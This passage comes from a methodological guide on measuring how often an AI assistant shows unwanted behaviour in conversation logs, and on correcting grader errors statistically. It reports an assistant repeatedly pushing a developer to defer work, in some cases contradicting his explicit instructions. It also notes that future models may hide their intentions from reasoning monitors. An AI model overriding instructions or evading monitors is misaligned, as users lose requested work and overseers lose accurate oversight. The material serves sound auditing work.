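A model grader can apply the whole definition. It can compare the request with the work done, and so distinguish an offer to update the manual from a request for permission to change eight more files. It needs the tool calls, the closing message and the original request, which may be many turns back in a long session. It is the most expensive of the three counters to run, and would probably cost much more than the $49 per 100,000 conversations that Tamkin and colleagues estimated, because a coding session with hundreds of tool calls contains far more text than a chat. Its mistakes are also harder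 to predict than those of a phrase search, so the auditor has to measure its error rate before relying on its counts.

The wording of the auditor's question strongly affects the results. In guidance for the outside groups that used its analysis tool, Anthropic explained that if a question demands a judgment about every conversation, Claude will produce one even when there is nothing to judge. Asked to criticise a conversation in which the assistant behaved well, Claude will find a criticism, however small, and state it plainly. Anthropic gives the example of a question about each user's attitude to running. A user who asked for book recommendations could be recorded as disliking running, on the grounds that reading is a stationary activity.

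An auditor who asked "How did the assistant fail to finish the task?" would get a failure reported for almost every turn. The measured rate would be close to 100% both before and after a real onset, so the chart would not show when the behaviour began. Anthropic recommends allowing an answer such as "nothing notable", or first using a separate classifier to select the relevant conversations.

The names the tool gives groups of conversations also tend to overstate problems. Its instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude leans towards finding an issue. The tool can label agreement with the user "uncritical sycophancy" and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". The names also tend to reflect the most worrying conversations in a group. A group called "abandons tasks to demand permission" might consist mostly of polite offers to update the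 manual.

Anthropic advises measuring prevalence with fixed categories, and overstated cluster names are another reason to do so. Small differences in how Claude describes a behaviour can split it across several clusters, and the tool may merge unrelated behaviours that are too rare to report separately. The tool also puts each conversation in only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics.

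For early stopping, an auditor could ask the grader which of these best describes the end of the turn:

- The user had not asked for any work.
- The assistant had completed the requested work.
- Requested work remained, and the assistant needed the user before doing any more of it.
- Requested work remained, and the assistant could have done more of it.
- The transcript does not contain enough information to tell.

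Only the fourth answer counts towards the pattern. None of the answers uses a word like "abandoned" or "pestered", and at least one fits an ordinary turn. It also helps to have the grader name the part of the request left undone, so that a person can check the label in a few seconds.

### A definition that widened three times

The software developer Andrew Stellman ran into several of these problems while investigating his own assistant. In a 2026 article for O'Reilly, he describes using Anthropic's Claude Cowork to plan work on an open-source project and give instructions to another agent. There was no deadline, and he had told Cowork to fix every outstanding problem in the current release. It kept proposing to leave some for a later release that he hadn't planned. In one message it quoted his instruction accurately and still listed items as "acceptable to defer".

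Stellman had Cowork search about six weeks of his chats for every time it had pressured him to defer work. It found more than a dozen cases, including five in which it had directly contradicted an instruction in the conversation. This is good evidence that the behaviour was real and recurred, but it can't show how common the behaviour was, because Stellman doesn't say how many turns the search covered. His request also assumed that there were cases to find, much like the forced questions in Anthropic's guidance. The five contradictions are stronger evidence than the rest because a reader can compare the instruction with the proposal.

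One of his attempted repairs was a ban on ending replies with "want me to X", which he replaced within a day without having seen it fail. When he had asked the assistant to examine its own behaviour, its answers suggested that it would switch to wordings such as "your call" or "the next step is X". A model's prediction about itself is weak evidence, and Stellman warns that models invent plausible explanations for what they do. But he had already seen something similar happen with the phrase "carry-forward". The assistant said it had been using the phrase to push work into an imaginary release, and within a day it had deferred 11 of 15 code-review findings anyway.

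Stellman's replacement rule describes how a reply should end and doesn't depend on particular words. After finishing a piece of work, the assistant should stop without proposing a next action, announcing future work or leaving anything waiting for his signal. The old endings had not returned after hundreds of turns. He is cautious about this result because he may have learned to avoid prompting the behaviour, and in other work he had already found the same pressure appearing where the rule didn't apply.

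Stellman first described the problem as "deferral pressure", the habit of moving work to a later release. He widened this to "velocity pressure", a general push to ship and wrap up, and then to "continuation pressure", in which every reply leaves a next action waiting for the user. Wendi Soto, a cybersecurity researcher who read a draft, proposed the even broader idea that the assistant "can't leave a loop open", which Stellman thinks is probably right.

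This is a reasonable way to understand a behaviour, but it would make the count unreliable if each new definition applied only from the day someone thought of it. For example, a team might read 2,000 turns a month from an assistant whose behaviour never changes. Every month, 10 turns defer requested work, 40 push to wrap up in some way, and 120 leave some next action waiting, with each group including the one before it.

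| Month | Definition in use | Turns counted | Recorded rate | Rate under January's definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Defers requested work | 10 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| February | Pushes to wrap up | 40 | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| March | Leaves a next action waiting | 120 | 6.0% | 0.5% |

The recorded rate rises twelvefold in two months only because the definitions change. Even if the assistant had improved in March and left only 60 actions waiting, the team would have recorded 3.0%, a sixfold rise. The team can adopt the wider definition as long as it relabels January and February. If it keeps the narrow label as a subcategory, it can report both trends.

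The wider definitions also cover different behaviour from the rule for early stopping. Stellman's replacement rule forbids asking "Want me to update the manual as well?" after finished work, but Anthropic's guides allow such offers. An auditor who used Stellman's rule to count unfinished tasks would include many finished ones.

A definition can also widen without anyone rewriting it. Stellman says he now notices the behaviour the way people notice a typo once they have seen it. Someone who reads January's turns first and March's last may spot more cases by the end, which would make March look worse. Shuffling the turns and hiding their dates prevents this.

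### Phrase lists that find what they came from

An auditor with a fixed definition can still find a false increase if the phrase list comes only from recent examples. If complaints arrive in March, the auditor may list typical phrases from that month's bad replies and search the whole log for them. But assistants change their wording from version to version, so the search may miss earlier cases of the same behaviour. The usual phrase may have been "Let me know if I should go on" in January and "Want me to keep going?" in March.

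Suppose the assistant stops early in 4% of turns in both months, and the phrase list catches 90% of March's cases but only 30% of January's. The search will return 3.6% for March and 1.2% for January, so the habit will seem to have tripled. The reasoning is circular, because the auditor chose phrases that were common in March and then used them to show that the habit was more common in March. A quick check is to build a second list from January's bad replies and run it on both months. If the March list shows a rise and the January list shows a fall, much of the apparent change is probably a change in wording. A model grader can have the same fault if all the examples in its instructions are recent, though unfamiliar wording should affect it less.

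An auditor can also group texts without choosing any phrases beforehand. Gruber (2026) describes a project in which Louis Abraham grouped the descriptions of pull requests (proposed changes to a software project's code) by the words in them and got eight styles of writing. One style made up 1.0% of descriptions at the start of 2025 and 45% by the middle of 2026. This method avoids relying on a list drawn from recent complaints, but it measures a style rather than a specific behaviour. The share could have grown because more people were having Claude write their descriptions, even if Claude's style had stayed the same. For an audit, the method is more useful for discovering which phrases were typical of each period than for counting a behaviour.

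The remedy for circularity is to collect examples from the whole period before settling on a counter:

1. Draw the same number of random turns from every month and model version, for example 200 from each. If the pattern occurs in 4% of turns, each batch will contain about eight examples. If it occurs in 0.5%, there will be only about one, so the auditor should add turns from every month after which the user wrote just "continue" or "go ahead". Complaint transcripts can help too, but most of them will be recent.
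2. Label these turns with the dates hidden, and revise the definition until it covers the hard cases. It helps if two people do this separately, because their disagreements show where the wording is vague.
3. Freeze the definition and the counter. For a phrase search, this means saving the exact list and the parts of the transcript it covers. For a grader, it also means saving the instructions, the settings and the precise version of the model.
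4. Run the frozen counter over the whole log, including any months that somebody has already counted. After any later change, give the counter a new version number and run it over everything again.

An auditor can easily rerun a revised phrase search while the transcripts still exist. The "absolutely right" script, for example, has a command for processing old sessions. Model graders are harder to rerun because a provider may withdraw the model halfway through an audit, and the auditor then has to relabel the whole log with a new one. If the older transcripts have expired, the auditor can run the new model on the surviving transcripts that the old model labelled, to see how much the two disagree before joining their results into one series.

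## Measuring the counter's errors and correcting for them

A frozen counter applies the same rule to every month, but it will still get some turns wrong. Its *sensitivity* is how often it flags a turn that has the pattern, and its *specificity* is how often it does not flag a turn that lacks the pattern. A counter with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 misses one in five turns that have the pattern and wrongly flags one in a hundred that don't. If only a few turns in a thousand have the pattern, most of this counter's flags will be false. The share of flags that are correct is the counter's *precision*.

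An auditor can't take these numbers from a tool's published accuracy. Anthropic warns that its analysis tool's 94% accuracy applies to conversation topics, not to judgments of model behaviour. Even 94% would be far too low for a rare habit, because a grader that wrongly flagged 6% of ordinary turns would give a rate of 6% for a habit that never occurred.

### Checking the counter against human readers

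To measure the errors, people have to label some of the same turns by hand. Their sample should contain both flagged and unflagged turns from every month and every model version. Flagged turns alone would show the precision but none of the missed cases, and a random sample would contain very few cases. The usual solution is to sample flagged turns at a higher rate than unflagged ones, then weight the results to correct for this. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) over-represents rare categories in the samples for its raters, then uses such weights to check its graders.

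In an invented month of 10,000 turns, a grader flags 300, and readers check 600 turns:

| | Turns in the log | Turns read | Pattern found | Estimated cases in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 300 | 200 | 135 | about 203 |
| Not flagged | 9,700 | 400 | 2 | about 49 |

The grader caught about 203 of 252 cases, so its sensitivity is about 0.81. It wrongly flagged about 97 of the 9,748 other turns, so its specificity is about 0.99. Counting the 600 turns without applying the weights would greatly overstate sensitivity, at 0.99, and understate specificity, at 0.86.

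The sensitivity estimate depends heavily on the two missed cases. If the readers had found four, the estimate would have dropped to 0.68. Reading more unflagged turns makes it more reliable, especially where misses are likely. For early stopping, the auditor could treat unflagged turns after which the user wrote only "continue" as a separate group with its own weight.

As when settling the definition, the readers shouldn't know the date or the model version, which can take some work to hide because both also appear inside tool results. They shouldn't see the grader's answer either. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) acknowledges that its labelling form showed the grader's answer, which makes people more likely to agree with it and makes the grader look more accurate than it is.

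People also tend to miss things they rarely see. Epping and Caplin (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, studied this on a medical labelling platform. They kept the true share of positives at 20% but set the share among items with feedback to either 20% or 50%. They recommend adjusting that share to reduce misses, and asking labellers for probabilities as well as yes/no labels. In an audit, the pattern may appear in only one turn out of 200, so the extra flagged turns in the readers' sample probably help keep them alert.

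At least two people should label some of the same turns separately. Their raw agreement can be misleading for a rare pattern, because two readers who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever they read. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa equals 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree no more than chance would produce. If two readers each find the pattern in 20 of 500 turns, but only 12 of these are the same turns, they agree on 484 turns, or 96.8%. Chance alone would give 92.3%, because each answers "no" 96% of the time, so kappa is only 0.58. A kappa this low usually means the definition needs more work, since a grader can't match the readers more closely than they match each other without favouring one of them.

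The readers then have to settle their disagreements, because the corrections below treat the human labels as correct. Pinterest, for example, checks its grader against the majority vote of three human labels.

### Correcting the observed rate

Flagged turns consist of real cases that the counter caught and ordinary turns that it flagged by mistake. If *t* is the true rate, the observed rate is therefore:

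observed rate = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × *t* + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives the *Rogan-Gladen correction*, which W. J. Rogan and B. Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

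In an invented audit, a counter with a sensitivity of 0.80 flags 1.2% of turns before a release and 3.0% after it. The correction depends strongly on the specificity:

| | Observed rate | Corrected, specificity 0.99 | Corrected, specificity 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.2% | 0.25% | −0.38% |
| After | 3.0% | 2.53% | 1.91% |

With a specificity of 0.99, the apparent 2.5-fold rise is really tenfold. False flags add about one percentage point to both observed rates, which makes the pattern look more common before the release than it was. The counter's precision also rises from 17% to 68%, although the counter hasn't changed. Precision depends on how common the pattern is, so an auditor can't assume that the precision measured in one month holds in another.

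With a specificity of 0.985, the corrected earlier rate is negative, which is impossible. False flags alone should have produced an observed rate of about 1.5%, but the counter reported only 1.2%. Either the true specificity is higher, or the earlier sample contained unusually few flags by chance. The two specificities are very hard to distinguish by hand-labelling, since 400 ordinary turns would produce about four false flags under one and six under the other. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* reports the same problem with real data, from a check of whether items recommended by language models existed in a catalogue. For the film collection MovieLens, the specificity estimate was based on three labelled items, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

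It is better to report the rise in percentage points than as a ratio, which would be infinite if the negative rate were replaced with zero. The difference barely depends on the specificity in this example, because the rate rises by about 2.3 points in both columns. If the counter's errors stayed the same, the auditor can be fairly confident of that increase, but much less confident that it was tenfold.

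*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses a model as a grader, labelling a sample of content each day to estimate what share of views went to rule-breaking content. If the true rate is 0.1% and the grader wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable content, about half of its flags are false and the measured rate nearly doubles. Missing a tenth of the real cases would lower the rate by only a tenth. Pinterest therefore writes the grader's instructions mainly to avoid false flags. It normally publishes the uncorrected rate, but corrects it when the share of acceptable content wrongly flagged exceeds roughly a tenth of the measured rate. In the invented audit, that share is more than four-fifths of the earlier rate, so the raw figures would be very misleading.

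The correction doesn't work when the counter finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines graders for AI agents that carry out transactions. In one analysis, the grader flagged no turns, while people confirmed 23 defects. The corrected rate was zero or below at every sensitivity the analysts assumed. *Catching One in Five* also warns against mixing units. Its sensitivity of about 0.2 was the share of defect patterns that the grader recognised, but correcting a rate per turn requires the share of defective turns that the grader flagged.

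A counter's total can match the readers' total because its false flags and misses cancel, so a match may also give an auditor false reassurance. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the grader's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives changed the overall rate by only four percentage points. How far the errors cancel depends on the true rate. For the counter in the invented audit, they balance when the true rate is about 4.8%. The counter overstates lower rates and understates higher ones, so it makes every change look smaller than it is. A test in one bad month could therefore make the counter look accurate even though it would understate the trend.

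### Combining many machine labels with a few human ones

*Prediction-powered inference* corrects the rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of turns, and the auditor subtracts their rate from the grader's rate on the same turns. The auditor then subtracts this difference from the grader's rate for the whole log.

For example, a grader flags 3.0% of 50,000 turns. In a random sample of 2,000 of those turns, it flags 62 (3.1%) and readers find 52 cases (2.6%). The grader overstates the rate in the sample by 0.5 points, and subtracting that from 3.0% gives an estimate of 2.5% for the whole log. The readers' 2.6% is also a fair estimate, but it doesn't use the grader's results for the other 48,000 turns.

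A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much the grader counts:

estimate = readers' rate in the sample + *λ* × (grader's rate in the log − grader's rate in the sample)

If *λ* is 0, the grader has no effect on the estimate, and if *λ* is 1, the result is the simple version above. The method sets *λ* to the value that should make the estimate most precise. For a poor grader, that value is close to 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human labels.

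Two recent papers reach different conclusions about which correction to use. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prefer PPI++. They proved that the Rogan-Gladen correction is less precise in large samples, even than the simple version of prediction-powered inference, unless the grader is perfect. They then tested the methods on people's choices between answers from Claude Opus 4 and three other models, using 10% of the human choices for the correction. Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% confidence intervals for the share of wins had these average widths, on a scale from 0 to 1:

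| Method | Average width of the interval |
|---|---|
| PPI++ | 0.27–0.30 |
| Simple prediction-powered inference | 0.35–0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |

The Rogan-Gladen intervals were almost useless, but the graders were poor. Their sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 0 for a grader that guesses and 1 for a perfect one, ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The rates being estimated were also close to half, whereas most unwanted behaviours are much rarer.

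Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works when the true rate changes after people have labelled the sample. In their simulation, the true rate was 50% and the rate in the labelled sample ranged from 25% to 75%. Prediction-powered inference was biased whenever the two rates differed, but Rogan-Gladen was not.

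In the invented audit, the grader's rate before the release is 1.2%, which is 0.95 points above the true rate of 0.25%. If the auditor subtracts the same 0.95 points from the grader's later rate of 3.0%, the corrected rate is 2.05%, well below the true 2.53%, and the audit understates the increase. The grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, but there are now more real cases for it to miss, and the misses offset some of the false flags. Prediction-powered inference therefore needs a new random sample of human labels for each period, but Rogan-Gladen can reuse old labels as long as the grader's error rates are constant.

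Lee and colleagues also show how to divide human labels between real cases and ordinary turns. They suggest labelling about ten of each, roughly estimating the two error rates, and then using a formula to divide the remaining labels. For the counter in the invented audit, at an observed rate of 3.0%, the formula gives about seven ordinary turns for every real case. More labels go to estimating specificity because false flags affect the result more than missed cases do.

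Sometimes the auditor can get a more precise estimate from human labels alone. On a public set of chatbot comparisons, Lee and colleagues found that none of seven graders, even after correction, gave a more precise estimate than the same number of human labels did without a grader. For the invented audit, with randomly chosen labels, their formula shows that after the release the corrected estimate has about 11% less variance than a purely human count, but before the release, when the pattern is rare, it has more than six times as much. The grader is still useful for finding likely cases for the readers to check.

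*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a third method, for when human labels are scarce. It estimates the true rate and the grader's error rates together, keeping the error rates within limits calculated from the human labels. The estimate can't fall below zero. The limits can introduce some bias, but they reduced the average squared error by up to about 9% compared with similar methods. A version that treated the grader's confident and unconfident answers separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when there were few human labels, as there are at the start of most audits.

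### When the counter's errors change with the assistant

Auditors often measure a counter's error rates on one group of texts and assume that the same rates apply to another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this when it used a model to judge whether points from different peer reviewers were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and the study used these figures to correct its results. But the test set contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the study calls it a "plausible but untested assumption" that the error rates also apply to those pairs. An auditor who labels only March's turns and uses the results to correct January's count also assumes that the counter's error rates were the same in both months.

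A trend is most misleading when the counter's error rates change at the same time as the assistant. For example, an assistant might stop early in 2% of turns both before and after an update, but the new version often ends with a list of possible next steps, which the grader sometimes mistakes for unfinished work. The grader's sensitivity stays at 0.80, while its specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97. The observed rate then rises from 2.6% to 4.5%, even though the true rate hasn't changed. If the auditor corrects both figures with the old error rates, they become 2.0% and 4.5%, which makes the false rise larger.

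Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar failure with real models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was little better than chance at judging Gemma's answers but noticeably better at judging Qwen's. When Fiedler used one set of error rates for both models, the Rogan-Gladen correction estimated that Gemma was 33 points less accurate than Qwen, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. With separate error rates, the correction no longer gave a confidently wrong result, but its interval was too wide to be useful. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but estimated its lead at about 15 points, three times the true size.

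Fiedler recommends calculating sensitivity plus specificity minus one for each model and distrusting a comparison between two models if their results clearly differ. This check is sensible, but it can miss the problem when a pattern is rare. In the early-stopping example, the figure falls only from 0.79 to 0.77, yet the measured rate nearly doubles. For a rare pattern, the auditor should also compare the specificities.

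Reading flagged turns from both versions is a quick way to do this. In the example, readers would confirm about 124 of 200 flags from the old version and about 70 of 200 from the new one. Multiplying each observed rate by the share of flags confirmed gives 1.6% both times, so the whole increase came from false flags. Under a similar rule at Pinterest, staff who see a sudden rise rerun the labelling on the same sample and send the flags that most affect the estimate to human experts before accepting that anything has changed.

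This check doesn't reveal a change in sensitivity. To detect one, people must also read unflagged turns from both versions. Graders that read a model's reasoning are particularly prone to such changes. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe how OpenAI uses these graders to detect actions such as deceiving the user about tool use. OpenAI fixes each grader's instructions before a release and uses the same ones on real traffic afterwards, so the definition doesn't drift. But Williams and colleagues note that future models may reason less legibly or learn to hide their intentions. The same grader would then miss more cases, and the measured rate could fall while the behaviour became more common.

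### The 2023 dispute over whether GPT‑4 had got worse

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) shows how much a counter can affect the result. The paper compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT‑4 and GPT‑3.5. One test used 50 easy programming problems. An answer counted as "directly executable" if an online judge accepted it exactly as the model wrote it, which required valid Python that passed the judge's tests.

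| | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4, answer as written | 52% | 10% |
| GPT‑4, text around the code removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT‑3.5, answer as written | 22% | 2% |
| GPT‑3.5, text around the code removed | 46% | 48% |

The June versions often put formatting marks around the code, which made the judge reject it. With the marks removed, GPT‑4's code had improved. The prompt had asked for code only, so adding the marks was still a failure to follow instructions, and it could break software that ran the answers automatically. The drop from 52% to 10% fairly reflects that failure, but it is very poor evidence that GPT‑4 had become worse at programming.

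The same study contains an even larger effect of this kind. GPT‑4 followed an instruction to answer yes or no in square brackets 99.5% of the time in March and 0.5% in June. The June version used the brackets but wrote "[Yes]" with a capital letter, which counted as a failure. A strict format can also make a later model look better. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, GPT‑4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the surrounding software could not read the March version's answers. In the study's example, the March version had found the right answer.

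*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response to the first version of the study, argued that the study had found changes in behaviour but no loss of ability. It also criticised a test that asked the models whether numbers were prime, because all 500 numbers were prime. Such a test measures only sensitivity, so a model that always answers "prime" gets a perfect score. When the critics tried 500 numbers that were not prime, they found that the March version of GPT‑4 almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "not prime". They concluded that all the versions were equally bad at the task.

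The revised study of October 2023 used 500 primes and 500 other numbers, and GPT‑4's accuracy still fell, from 84% in March to 51% in June. The March version correctly identified about 70% of the numbers that were not prime, so it wasn't just guessing "prime" every time. The critics' numbers were probably harder, because the critics had left out any with a factor below 30. In both tests, the June version called nearly everything "not prime".

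The critics also wrote that the study never checked whether the code was correct. That does not fit the revised version, which defines "directly executable" as passing the judge's tests and reports the results with the extra text removed. Their broader point was sound, since many readers had taken the study as proof that GPT‑4 was getting worse. Zou himself told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

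### Replacing the grader midway

Switching to a new grader can change the measured rate even when the true rate stays the same. If the true rate is 1%, a grader with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99 will give a measured rate of about 1.8%. A better grader, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.995, will give about 1.4%. The behaviour will seem to have become more than a fifth less common, and if the switch coincides with an attempted repair, the drop will look like a result of the repair.

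The auditor can usually fix this without new human labels. Fiedler notes that running the new grader on the turns people have already labelled is enough to calculate its error rates. The auditor then corrects each part of the series with the error rates of the grader that produced it. The labelled turns are therefore worth keeping, where privacy rules allow, even after the rest of the transcripts have expired.

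Some disagreement between two graders is random, so the auditor should also run the old grader twice on the same turns. Chen, Zaharia and Zou did the equivalent for GPT‑3.5 with a set of survey questions. The answers differed 27% of the time between the March and June versions, but they also differed 2.8% of the time between two runs of the March version and 7.0% of the time between two runs of the June version.

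A provider may also update the grader without changing its name. To catch this, the auditor can have the grader label the same few hundred turns every week, including a good number of real cases. If it starts to flag many more or fewer of them, the grader has changed.

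## Calculating the rate per turn and its uncertainty

The auditor calculates the rate by dividing the number of turns that show the pattern by a total. The choice of denominator can change the rate severalfold, and a sample often contains much less information than you would expect from its size.

### Choosing the denominator

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates rates per message as well as per user. Possible signs of psychosis or mania appeared in 0.01% of messages, compared with the 0.07% of weekly users mentioned earlier. For unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.03% of messages and 0.15% of users. The share of users is larger because a single message is enough to count someone. If the users with possible signs of psychosis or mania sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages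 showed those signs, and a smaller proportion did if they sent more.

The gap can be much wider. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a fault in August 2025 that sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong type of server. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour, yet about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. These figures are compatible because, at a steady 0.8%, someone who made 45 independent requests would have a 30% chance of at least one being misrouted, and a coding agent can make that many in a single turn.

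Rates per session are particularly risky for measuring a trend, because they can rise simply because sessions get longer. Suppose that throughout the year, each turn independently has a 2% chance of showing the pattern. If sessions have 5 turns, 9.6% of them will contain at least one occurrence (1 − 0.98⁵). If sessions lengthen to 15 turns, 26.1% will, nearly three times as many, with no change in the assistant's behaviour.

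False flags accumulate in the same way. A counter that wrongly flags 1% of turns will wrongly flag 5% of five-turn sessions and 14% of fifteen-turn sessions. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this problem in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, where one matching message could be enough to flag a whole conversation.

Each denominator is useful for something, and each can mislead:

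| Rate | What it measures | How it can rise without a change in the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of turns | How often the assistant does it | Users bring more of the work that provokes it |
| Share of sessions | How many pieces of work it affects | Sessions get longer |
| Share of users | How many people encounter it | People use the assistant more, or the analyst counts a month instead of a week |
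| Occurrences per 1,000 words | How dense a verbal habit is | Replies get shorter but keep the same closing phrase |
| Share of tool calls | How often tool use goes wrong | A new tool replaces five trouble-free calls with one |

For most audits, the share of turns that show the behaviour is the best main figure, because each turn is one opportunity for the assistant to behave well or badly. Some behaviours are possible only in certain turns. An assistant can stop early only if the user asked for work, so if such requests fall from 80% of turns to 40%, the rate per turn will halve even if the assistant handles them the same way. For these behaviours, it helps to also give the rate among the turns where they were possible.

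An auditor should also decide whether to count occurrences or the turns that contain them. If, in a sample of 100 replies, one uses an unwanted phrase once and another uses it nine times, there are 10 occurrences but only two affected turns. A single repetitive reply can sharply raise the number of occurrences while hardly changing the share of turns. Occurrences are worth counting if users complain about repetition within a reply. Otherwise, counting turns is safer, and the usual formulas for percentages apply because each turn either shows the pattern or doesn't.

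### The rate at each point in a conversation

Longer sessions can raise even the rate per turn if the assistant behaves worse late in a conversation. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* reports that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It may point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide but respond less safely after many more messages.

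Suppose an assistant shows a pattern in 1% of the first five turns of a session and 3% of later turns. If every session has 5 turns, the overall rate is 1%. If every session has 15, it is 2.3%. To check whether longer sessions explain a rise in the overall rate, the auditor can calculate separate rates for the first turn, turns 2 to 5, turns 6 to 15 and so on, in each period. If none of these rates has changed, longer sessions explain the rise. If only the later turns got worse, the auditor should look for a change that matters mainly in long conversations, such as a new rule for shortening the history.

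Late turns also come only from long sessions, which may involve harder work from the start. The auditor can allow for this by comparing early and late turns only within sessions that reached 15 turns.

### Why turns are not independent

If 200 of 10,000 turns show the pattern, the rate is 2%. The usual 95% confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true rate in about 95 of 100 repeated samples, is:

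rate ± 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate) / number of turns)

This gives 1.73% to 2.27%. But the formula assumes that turns are independent, and turns from one session usually aren't. They share a user, a task and a history, so an assistant that has stopped early once in a session may well do it again. Anthropic's routing fault also tended to recur, because the routing was "sticky" and once a request had gone to the wrong server, the follow-up requests were likely to go there too.

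The *design effect* measures how much information this costs. *GYROval* (2026), a test of the cultural values in language models, gives the formula, which comes from the statistician Leslie Kish:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the average number of turns from each session, and *ρ* measures how alike those turns are. If *ρ* is 0, turns from one session are no more alike than turns from different sessions. If *ρ* is 1, all turns from a session have the same label, so the auditor learns no more from reading ten of them than from reading one.

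With sessions of 10 turns and a *ρ* of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The 10,000 turns therefore carry as much information as about 3,570 independent ones, and the interval widens to 1.54–2.46%. A rate of 2.4% in a later month would be outside the original interval but inside the wider one.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found effects of this size in tests of Anthropic's models. MGSM has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Allowing for the similarity between translations made the standard error, which determines the width of the interval, 1.88 times as large. By Kish's formula, that corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.28. For DROP, a reading test with about 9,600 questions on 588 passages, the standard error was 3.05 times as large, so the questions provided only as much information as about 1,030 independent ones. Conversation logs may have a higher or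 lower *ρ*, so an auditor should estimate it from the log.

In the formula, *m* counts only the sampled turns from a session, which may be far fewer than the session contains. Someone who draws 10,000 turns at random from many millions will rarely get two from the same session, so the design effect will be close to 1. The design effect matters much more when someone counts every turn in a small log. The same user can also contribute many sessions, and these may resemble one another too.

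### Heavy users and resampling

A few people can account for most instances of a pattern. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most of the emotional signals they tracked, most users showed the signal in fewer than 1% of their conversations or never. It appeared regularly only in the top tenth of users, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

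In an invented log, 99 people have 10 turns each, and 10 of these 990 turns show a pattern. The 100th person has 1,000 turns, of which 200 show it. The overall rate is 10.6%, but without that person it would be 1.0%. The usual formula gives an interval of 9.2–11.9%, which looks precise even though the result depends almost entirely on one user.

The practical remedy is to resample whole users, a form of *bootstrapping*:

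1. List every user in the sample.
2. Draw the same number of users at random from the list, allowing repeats. Some people will appear twice or more and others not at all.
3. Take all the sampled turns of each person drawn, as many times as that person appears, and calculate the rate.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and use the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In the invented log, more than a third of the draws leave out the heavy user and give a rate of about 1%. Others include that person two or three times. The interval runs from less than 1% to about 15%, which is appropriately wide because one user's habits are weak evidence about anyone else's. Resampling sessions would not capture this uncertainty if the heavy user had many sessions. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can resample by any grouping the analyst chooses.

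The auditor could also calculate each person's rate and average the results, which gives 1.2%. The overall rate describes a typical turn, while this average describes people's experience, counting each person equally. If the overall rate rises but the average doesn't, the auditor should check whether a few accounts are responsible.

Resampling doesn't work well with very few users. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as the usual minimum for the standard correction for clustering, and reports that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time do so 8–12% of the time. The METR transcripts described earlier came from seven employees, far below that minimum.

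To compare two periods, the auditor should draw from everyone who appears in either period, calculate both rates for each draw and record the difference. Many people will appear in both periods, so their individual habits will partly cancel out in the difference. Miller similarly recommends comparing two models' scores on each question before averaging.

Even a correctly calculated confidence interval covers only sampling error. Williams and colleagues tracked OpenAI's models week by week and found that, for the median behaviour, the rate varied more during one model's deployment than between successive models. Some of that variation may have come from changes to the system prompt. Two weeks can therefore differ clearly even if the model is the same, so the auditor needs several weeks of data from both before and after a release.

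### Patterns in a few turns per 100,000

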